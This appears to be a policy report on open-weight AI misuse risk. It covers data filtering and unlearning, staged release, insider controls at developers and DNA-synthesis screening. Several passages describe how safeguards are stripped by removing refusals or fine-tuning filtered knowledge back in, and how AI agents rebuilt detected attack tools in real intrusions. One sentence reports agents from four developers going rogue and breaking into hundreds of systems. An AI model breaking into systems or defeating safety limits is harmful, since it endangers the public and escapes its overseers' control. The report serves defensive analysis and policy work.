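The 10% rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts, but the contrast with biology holds at almost any rate. A laboratory team that fails nine times out of ten loses weeks and materials on each failure, and its members may become ill.

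Real attacks support the same conclusion. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted a Russian cyber espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine. The operators had automated much of their work, and when security products detected one of their tools, AI agents rebuilt it. Another case that Anthropic disrupted in this period involved criminals whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them collected login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

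Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. All these attackers used generally available Claude models weaker than Fable or Mythos, so they did not need an unrestricted version. The conclusion is well supported for ordinary intrusions, where speed and the number of targets matter most. However, Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches, and these presumably do not include the most careful state operations.

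### Whether a private group could now match a state

In cyber operations, a small private group can already do much of what a state's hackers did a few years ago. It can break into many organisations at once and steal data on a scale that used to take a large team. The best state operations are harder to match, because an attack like Stuxnet depends on inside knowledge of the target. An intelligence service can get that knowledge from spies and intercepted messages, but a better model doesn't supply it.

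Nuclear weapons remain out of reach for private groups, and AI has changed this very little. The obstacle is still obtaining nuclear material, which governments can control, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* notes when it contrasts nuclear threats with biological ones. Obtaining material is also the main obstacle to a radiological weapon, though the engineering is far simpler.

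A competent chemistry company could probably make a small quantity of a known chemical weapon without AI, as Aum's chemists did. A repurposed model might suggest new molecules or help solve a production problem. The company would still lack a factory that could produce tons of the material and a way to deliver it, which made chemical weapons useful to armies. It wouldn't need either to attack a crowded building. AI therefore adds least to private groups that were already dangerous, and it doesn't yet let them match a state's capabilities.

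Biological weapons are the hardest to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in September 2026, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI already made the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would within two or three years. The experts were most worried about help for less skilled people and states, but the trials with beginners found little effect in the laboratory. Skilled people can correct a model's mistakes and carry out its better suggestions, so a few trained biologists with a proper laboratory are probably the private group that gains most.

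Such a group still couldn't reproduce the Soviet programme, with its production plants and test ranges, but it might not want to. Most national programmes were small and unsuccessful, so they would be much easier to match. A well-equipped company with an unrestricted model could plausibly reach their level in research and planning. No published trial has tested whether it could also make something that worked reliably outside the laboratory, which is where most of those programmes failed.

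## Can limits be built that the controller cannot remove?

No published safeguard stops someone with a model's weights and enough data, computing power and skill from restoring what the developer tried to remove. Some safeguards make this considerably harder, and the most durable ones limit the model's knowledge rather than train it to refuse requests.

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge they withhold stays in the model. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by deleting documents about it from the pre-training data, which researchers call data filtering. If someone then removes the refusals, the model will answer any question about dangerous viruses, but its answers will contain little information.

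### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The most detailed public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

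The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms typical of writing on biological threats, and about 92% had too few to need a closer look. A small AI classifier then judged the rest. Running it took about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents, including much harmless biology.

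The researchers tested the models on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. The public test they started from was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a format in which a model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

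The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed. The filter's effect survived up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best defences added after pre-training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text quickly weakened those defences but left the filter's effect intact. This is useful because organisations often train open-weight models on their own documents and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

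Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. As a share of the text the model had originally read, it comes to

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. The expert-made collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it covered only harmless stand-ins. Truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the text has to be, so it is hard to say how much protection the difficulty of obtaining it gives.

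Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information they were given. The filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions when each came with the relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage has less need of the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a long project that draws on hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject, but can search for it, does complex work as well as one that has that knowledge. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so filtering may still offer some protection when a model can search.

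The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases it raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the invented documents made them more familiar with the subject.

All of these models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size. The experiments show that filtering can keep a set of facts out of a model, but they provide little evidence on whether filtering would stop a model as large as Kimi K3 from helping with laboratory work.

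### Why results differ

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several broader biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two scored about equally on biology, so the reduction seems to have made no substantial difference.

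This is mainly evidence about halving the data, and a model may still learn a subject from half the material on it. It is weaker evidence about removing a topic altogether, and the two models also differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, which is hard to check because developers seldom publish how much they removed.

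A model can learn from small amounts of material that filtering leaves in its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from almost entirely English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge because models small enough for their budget know too little about weapons for a test to be informative.

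Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead of tokens gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on medical exam questions and lost little ability in other areas. Token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, despite a common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions it doesn't understand.

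Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. If that trend continued, filtering would affect the largest models most, but Kimi K3 is about 1,500 times the size of the largest model in this study, so the trend may not extend that far.

In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering. It removed medical documents and, at intervals throughout pre-training, trained the model against some of the removed text. The model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much medical text to recover as a model trained with filtering alone. That was still only about 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels, or 0.01% of the 20 billion or so tokens used in pre-training. Recovery can therefore remain fairly easy even after a large relative improvement.

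Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, so the amounts of text in the two studies are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's model had still not fully caught up on medical exam questions when the further training ended.

Filtering probably works best on precise scientific knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents. It does little about a model's tone or its readiness to comply, which don't depend on particular facts. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and removing a model's ability to find flaws in a program would also stop it from helping to fix them. Filtering may therefore be weakest against cyberattacks, which may also be where it would be most useful, because an unrestricted model can do most of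 the work of an attack by itself.

Most developers say little about how they choose training data for safety. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Six of the models' technical reports mentioned the practice, some in only a sentence or two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described removing personal data and adult content from a new model's training text, but left filters aimed at individual harms to future work.

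### Making a finished model forget

Two other kinds of defence start from a model that already has the knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge of one subject without affecting the rest. Tamper-resistant training aims to make it hard for later training to restore that knowledge or the model's willingness to discuss the subject. A developer could apply either method without repeating months of pre-training.

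Further training has undone the published defences of both kinds, including those designed to resist it. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest that such methods might be more durable if developers applied them during pre-training, and Glarou and Jaggi's result provides some support for this.

Tamper-resistant training methods may be worth adding to filtering. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, one such method made models worse at using hazardous information included in the question, which filtering could not do. The combination still did not withstand every kind of tampering the researchers tried. None of the ten technical reports from 2025 mentioned tamper-resistant training.

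### Leaving viruses out of biology models

Data filtering is the usual safeguard for models that work directly on DNA or proteins, because many of them can't be trained to refuse requests. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. They did this to make the models poor at designing or evaluating human viruses while keeping them useful for the rest of biology.

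To measure how well filtering training data works, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and almost unchanged on others. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved from the smallest size to the largest by only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but by 99% as much on other proteins.

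Retraining the largest model to recover the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could eventually become a real obstacle, but models of this kind are usually far smaller than general-purpose ones. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had already judged the exclusion in Evo 2 a weak safeguard on its own.

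These measurements concern predictions about proteins, and nobody has worked out how they translate into the ability to cause harm. Much of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection for other families. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact differences between sizes are somewhat uncertain.

One result was that the models needed data on a family of viruses to become good at it, and learned little about it from data on other families. If that is right, controlling the data could work better than controlling the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for pathogen data, based on how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers had already backed data controls in principle at a conference marking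 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so the controls would be most useful for data that laboratories have yet to produce.

### Testing and releasing in stages

Since a determined person who downloads the model can probably undo any of these limits, a developer has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without them. To do that, the developer has to remove the refusals from a copy before publishing the weights, perhaps train it further in a dangerous subject, and test what it can do.

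OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, in the worst-case study of biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model stayed below the threshold for high risk. The study assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Gpt-oss was the only one of the ten model families in Casper and colleagues' survey whose developer reported tests of this kind, though the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

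UK AISI recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models for the same reason. An auditor who can only prompt the model can test how the published version behaves, but not how it could behave after someone modifies it.

Staged release means giving a model first to a few users, or only through the developer's own service, and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in early 2019 for fear of fake news, spam and impersonation, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026). Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short staged release. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the Inkling models, commits to staged releases and to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". The company also considers whether defenders are ready for a model, and is studying whether dangerous abilities can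 be separated from general ones.

During each stage of a staged release, the developer can watch how people use the model or cancel the release. Defenders can also use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, and those fixes stay useful after the weights are public.

Casper and colleagues describe some ways to let outsiders run a model without giving them all of it. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that every answer passes through them, but this slows the model down, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie the model to certified chips that won't run an altered copy, though many users don't have this special hardware. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form and remain the only one able to prepare questions for it, but existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and leading models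 have thousands of times as many. These methods come closest to limits that a user can't remove, and they work by withholding the full control that open weights normally give.

No one is required to take these measures. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers alone decide whether to publish weights, and that no shared standards guide the decision. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Britain and the United States published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, before the weights came out. The model's safeguards had failed in the tests, but Moonshot AI still published the weights.

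### What could bind a developer

Filtering and unlearning can make it harder for a downloader to restore the missing knowledge, but they hardly constrain the company that built the model. It still has the documents it left out, or can collect them again, and it has the computers and staff to train the knowledge back in. It could also keep a second version trained on the unfiltered data.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models that store knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate modules. Removing a module leaves a model much like one that never saw the material, and one training run can replace the five needed to produce separate filtered models. A developer could then give most customers a version without virology and give vaccine researchers the full model. If the developer stored the modules separately,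 a thief might also get an incomplete copy, but the developer can always put the modules back.

A biotechnology company that downloads a filtered model can't build a leading model itself, but it may well have the papers, data and trained staff that someone working at home would lack. Restoring the knowledge that filtering removed would cost little compared with an ordinary research budget. Filtering is therefore least effective against the kind of private group that probably has the most to gain from an unrestricted model in biology.

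When the controller is the developer, the limits have to apply to people as well as machines. Most leading developers have promised in writing to secure their weights, but securing weights does little to stop staff whose job is to run the model from removing its limits.

Requiring several people to approve a risky step covers part of that gap. Suppose one employee in 200 would knowingly go along with misuse. If a second person, chosen at random, has to agree, the chance that both would do so is

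1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

The figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the two decisions are independent. It is meaningless if the chief executive can choose or dismiss the second person. That person would need to answer to somebody else, such as an outside board.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Such a rule would also have to cover running helpful-only models and switching off classifiers. A developer could adopt the broader rule without new technology.

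Records that outsiders can check would make it harder for leaders to break their own rules in secret. Cryptographers have devised ways for a developer to prove claims about how it trained a model, such as that it left out certain data, without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that these proofs still take far too much computing for large models and cover only simple facts about the training. None of the technical reports they surveyed mentioned using such proofs. A proof would also cover only one model, so it could not show that the developer has no others.

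Auditors could instead compare a company's computing logs with its list of projects. That might reveal a secret training run that used thousands of chips for weeks, but removing a model's refusals takes far less computing. The work on GLM-5.3 took 2,200 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the 2.4 million that a developer with 100,000 chips has available each day. An auditor would have to look at who ran which version of a model, and for what purpose, to have much chance of finding such work.

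No leading developer is known to give outsiders a complete record of that kind. Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most companies' risk management was still voluntary. Six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, who could ask for such records, but nothing yet requires the companies to provide them.

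## What still stands in the way once the limits are gone?

An unrestricted model can give advice, but it can't supply DNA, a restricted chemical or enriched uranium. Someone who wants a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon still has to get materials, often from people who have a duty or a good reason to ask questions. These checks work the same way whether the buyer's advice came from a model, a textbook or a colleague. They are less effective against a company with a real laboratory than against a person acting alone, and they do little to stop cyber weapons.

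### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a supplier the sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. A piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person could use such pieces to reconstruct a virus, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains. In 2006, a reporter from The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat.

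Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. Members check the sequence and the customer, keep records, and have guidelines for reporting worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

Software first compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff can look more closely and ask the customer about the work. The customer check establishes whether buyers are who they claim to be and have a plausible reason to want the material.

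Neither check is much use alone. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, of which one is malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then face about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one. They can clear most of them only by finding out who is asking. (These numbers are invented.)

### The American rules in late 2026

For years, American suppliers screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the government's first voluntary guidance to 2010. The Biden administration later made screening a condition of federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules.

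The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

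The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier would see the order. New machines may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The government encourages manufacturers to replace these or buy them back but doesn't require it, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science.

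A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are a serious threat to a university, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI expects that some suppliers with both federally funded and private customers will screen everyone, while those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Biotechnology companies with private investors are probably among the private groups best placed to use an unrestricted model, and they may still buy from a supplier that checks nothing.

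The biosecurity experts whom 王 quotes mostly welcomed the policy but saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make misuse harder, but that a careful buyer could exploit some of its vague wording. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

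Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the gap for private buyers. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law that binds every supplier, whoever the customer is. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups had something to gain, since AI companies would presumably rather see new duties fall on DNA suppliers than on models, and suppliers that already screen would like their cheaper competitors to pay for it too. Still, cost to the industry is a weak argument against a law when the companies that would have to do the screening are asking for it.

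Binding rules are also rare elsewhere. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary, and the European Commission proposed a law in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes these efforts and one in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* attributes governments' reluctance to require screening partly to fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage. It presents a free, automated system that keeps customers' orders private, which would remove much of the reason for that fear.

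### Whether AI can design around the screening

Software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss one that AI has rewritten. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in Science. They used freely available design programs to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, and found that suppliers' screening software did not reliably flag the DNA for them. The researchers then developed and deployed a fix that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work as the originals do.

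The work took place on computers, so it didn't establish how many of the altered proteins would have worked. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design programs may not yet be able to keep a protein working while changing it enough for the repaired software to miss it.

In July 2026, much the same team published a harder test of four repaired screening programs. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that even a determined person would probably still have an order flagged. Several of the researchers work for DNA suppliers or companies that make screening software, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in the findings.

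The AI-designed bacterial viruses from the Arc Institute were still similar enough to natural ones for screening to recognise them, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats. The greater concern is about the future. If AI learns to design working proteins whose sequences barely resemble natural ones, comparing sequences will no longer reveal the danger. Software would have to predict what a protein does, and no such program is ready for use.

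NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, an experimental Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier could use the mark to tell where a design came from, but only if the design program had added it. Someone who controls an open-weight program could presumably switch the marking off or choose a program without it.

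### Pathogens, chemicals and nuclear material

Unlike the DNA policy, the rules on dangerous pathogens also bind private companies. An American laboratory must register with the government before it may hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. Federal inspectors visit the laboratory, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. These rules are effective at keeping out outsiders but less effective at stopping someone who already has permission. The anthrax letters of 2001, if the FBI was right, came from a scientist whose job was to work with anthrax.

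Oversight of research is patchier. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biology. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the "entirety of the biomedical research enterprise" must assess and monitor risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But the policy works through federal funding, which it bars for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or bring back an extinct one. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, reviews projects that might fall into these categories.

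虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, reports that the government plans to cover privately funded research through legislation, which Congress would have to pass. Some scientists think the rules already go too far. About half of the 40 projects the government had suspended since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording could prove too loose or too strict.

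Chemicals are harder to control because many ingredients of weapons also have large industrial uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies declare certain chemicals above set amounts. But the American programme for securing high-risk chemical sites, which checked staff against terrorism watch lists, lost its legal authority in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it.

Governments guard nuclear material most closely. Operators have to account for it, international inspectors compare their records with what is on site, and there are few places to get it. Radioactive sources are much more common, since hospitals and industry use them. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and obtained a real licence for such sources in 28 days. The episode showed that licensing depends on how well the regulator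 checks applicants, and the regulator later tightened its checks on new ones.

### Why a real company passes more easily

Most of these checks test whether a buyer looks like a legitimate organisation. A registered company with a laboratory, trained staff and several years of ordinary orders looks like one, whatever its leaders intend.

| Check | Lone person | Company with a real laboratory |
|---|---|---|
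| DNA supplier's customer check | Has no institution to vouch for them | Usually passes, and may already be a regular customer |
| US DNA policy of November 2026 | Not covered | Not covered unless it takes federal life sciences money |
| Registration to hold dangerous pathogens | Has almost no chance | Can apply, but must accept inspections and FBI checks |
| Purchase of restricted chemicals | Stands out | Can give a business reason, and leaves records |
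| Access to nuclear material | None | None, outside a small number of licensed operators |
| People who might notice and report it | Family, neighbours, sellers | Staff, suppliers, inspectors, investors |

A company can satisfy outsiders more easily than a lone person can. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that more people see what it does and some of them understand it. A lone person has no colleagues who could report them, but also has no one to help with the work.

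Police and intelligence services may also find suspicious purchases harder to spot when a company makes them. The man who made ricin in Cologne in 2018 came to police attention through online purchases that looked odd for a private person. The same purchases might have looked normal on a company's account.

An unrestricted model probably makes police work harder, because a plotter who gets advice from it doesn't have to approach people who might inform on them. Investigators then rely more on purchases to find plotters, so it matters a great deal whether suppliers report their suspicions.

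Some arithmetic shows how much. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from an American think tank, proposes that more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and that 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose the industry just meets both targets, and 90% of the suppliers that screen would catch a particular order. A supplier picked at random would then stop it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If someone placed the order with three such suppliers, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would ship it is

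1 − 0.72<sup>3</sup> ≈ 63%

and the chance that at least one would flag it is

1 − 0.28<sup>3</sup> ≈ 98%

If suppliers only refuse orders, a persistent buyer succeeds more often than not. If suppliers also report the orders they refuse, the police almost always get a warning, though it may come after the buyer has received the DNA. The November policy requires approved screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and this may be the policy's most useful provision.

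Investigators can also try to trace an attack to whoever was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to identify who caused an outbreak as a deterrent. The risk of being identified seems likely to influence a company's directors, who could lose their business and their freedom, but it would have less effect on someone who expects to die in the attack.

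### Who could notice the model itself

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face record who uploads a model and how often people download it. Uploaders often advertise that the refusals are gone, so these models are easy to find. But the site can't track what people do with a model after downloading it, or copies that they pass on in other ways. People often alter and redistribute open-weight models many times in different countries, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible for any harm.

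A cloud provider, which rents out computers, knows more about the customer. It has the customer's name, means of payment, and a record of how many chips they used and for how long. It generally doesn't look at what those chips are computing, and many customers would leave if it did. The amount of computing isn't very informative either, because 64 chips could have removed GLM-5.3's refusals in about a day and a half, and many AI startups run jobs of that size.

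In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would make it harder to rent computers under a false name, but a registered company could rent them under its own. A provider's records are more likely to help once police suspect someone and a court can order the provider to hand them over.

Researchers can trace altered models to some extent, but only those they can find. They can compare a published model with known originals to work out where it came from, and test whether it still refuses harmful requests. Some have found open-weight models that people had trained specifically for malicious tasks. Casper and colleagues consider tracing models after release an unsolved technical problem.

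A model running on its owner's machines is out of sight of all three. The download may have left a record, but thousands of other people downloaded the same file. An individual who bought the expensive hardware a large model needs might attract attention, but a drug company with a room full of servers would not. The developer of a closed model leaves even fewer traces for outsiders to find, since it doesn't need to download the model or, in many cases, rent a computer.

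### The case for guarding the physical steps

Since outsiders can seldom see the model, some people argue that governments should concentrate on the materials. A DNA order reveals what someone wants and who they are, as IFP notes, and outsiders can't learn either from a private conversation with a model. Checking orders works whether someone uses an open model, a closed model or no AI, and it doesn't require anyone to read scientists' conversations with AI. Governments can also tighten the checks later, while a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

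Improvement may also be fairly cheap. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, so a modest increase in staff could help.

Screening still has many gaps, as its supporters largely agree. Writing for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has championed screening for years, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances in the previous six months had forced them to change their strategy. They add that more capable AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless suppliers update them. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They still expect screening to succeed, but say they would give it lower priority if it became less reliable.

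Sentinel Bio now plans to extend its work to other points in the supply chain, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA). Contract and automated laboratories deserve the attention because they can provide the hands-on skill that a model lacks, and their staff can ask what an experiment is for. Gronvall would also put more money into vaccines and hospitals, because these help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) supports such preparations as one layer of defence among several but warns that they "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

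The argument for guarding materials is strongest for nuclear weapons, where controlling the material is nearly enough to prevent someone from building one. It is reasonable for biology if the rules cover private buyers and screening keeps up with what AI can design. Even then, these controls would protect better against a lone beginner than against a company whose orders look normal.

Screening by suppliers doesn't work for cyber weapons, because an attacker needs only a model, a computer and an internet connection, and no supplier ships a dangerous material that it could withhold. The nearest equivalent to a DNA supplier is the cloud provider that rents out the chips, which can see how much computing a customer buys but usually not what it is for. The remaining barrier is the target's own defence, which consists of patched software, alarms that somebody monitors, and backups that an intruder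 can't reach. A large bank can afford all of these, but a small hospital or town council often can't, and the models tested in 2026 could already break into small, weakly defended networks by themselves.

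## Is wide release or concentrated control the greater danger?

Anyone can remove the safety limits from a model whose weights are published. Keeping the weights private prevents this, but leaves a few companies with unrestricted versions that nobody outside can inspect. For weapons work, publishing the most capable models probably increases the danger overall, because it gives an unrestricted model to every company with a good laboratory as well as to individuals. This judgement depends on guesses about how many of them would misuse the model, and other reasonable guesses lead to the opposite conclusion.

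### The case for holding back the most capable weights

A developer that keeps a model closed for another six months loses six months of benefits but can still publish it later. If it publishes too early, it can't take the model back, and the harm is much harder to limit than the loss from waiting.

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders who make sexual abuse images of children favour open models because these run offline, where nobody moderates them. This crime needs no laboratory or rare materials, so we can infer little from the finding about whether weapons work would succeed. But it does show that some offenders choose unmonitored models when they could use monitored ones.

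Anthropic's practice fits the case for control. The company keeps its weights private, uses classifiers to guard its models and now wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. Some critics think it still underrates the problem. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that treats the safeguards trained into Claude as a key defence against misuse. Those safeguards offer no protection against another developer's open model. If a closed model is too dangerous to sell without classifiers, an open model of equal ability released months later will be at least as dangerous.

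Others suspect Anthropic's motives. One commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay on the benefits and drawbacks of release, found it convenient that the leading AI companies, and employees with large stakes in them, all believe open models lead to disaster. The conflict of interest is real and is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, though the company's warning about GLM-5.3 held up.

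Some American politicians are more concerned about where open-weight models come from than about open release itself. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairs called this a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. These measures might reduce dependence on China, but anyone could remove the refusals from an American open model too.

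### The case for open release

Supporters of open release worry most about concentrated power. If a handful of companies hold all the best models, everyone else depends on those companies being careful and honest. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms show how long a lapse can stay hidden. Restricting a model to its developer evidently doesn't guarantee that the developer controls it well. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that AI agents built by four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and public bodies.

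Casper has worked for years on the risks of open models, and still thinks it is hard to overstate the good they do by spreading influence and making safety research possible. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings and test it in ways a commercial service wouldn't allow. Defenders can use one without a supplier's permission, as Hugging Face's staff needed to do when they investigated the attack on their systems.

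Businesses have their own reasons to favour open models, which let a small company build a product without depending on a developer that may also be its competitor. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia circulated an industry letter defending open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs a large model needs chips.

For many countries, the alternative to an open model is a foreign company's service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. By one estimate, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China has about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws.

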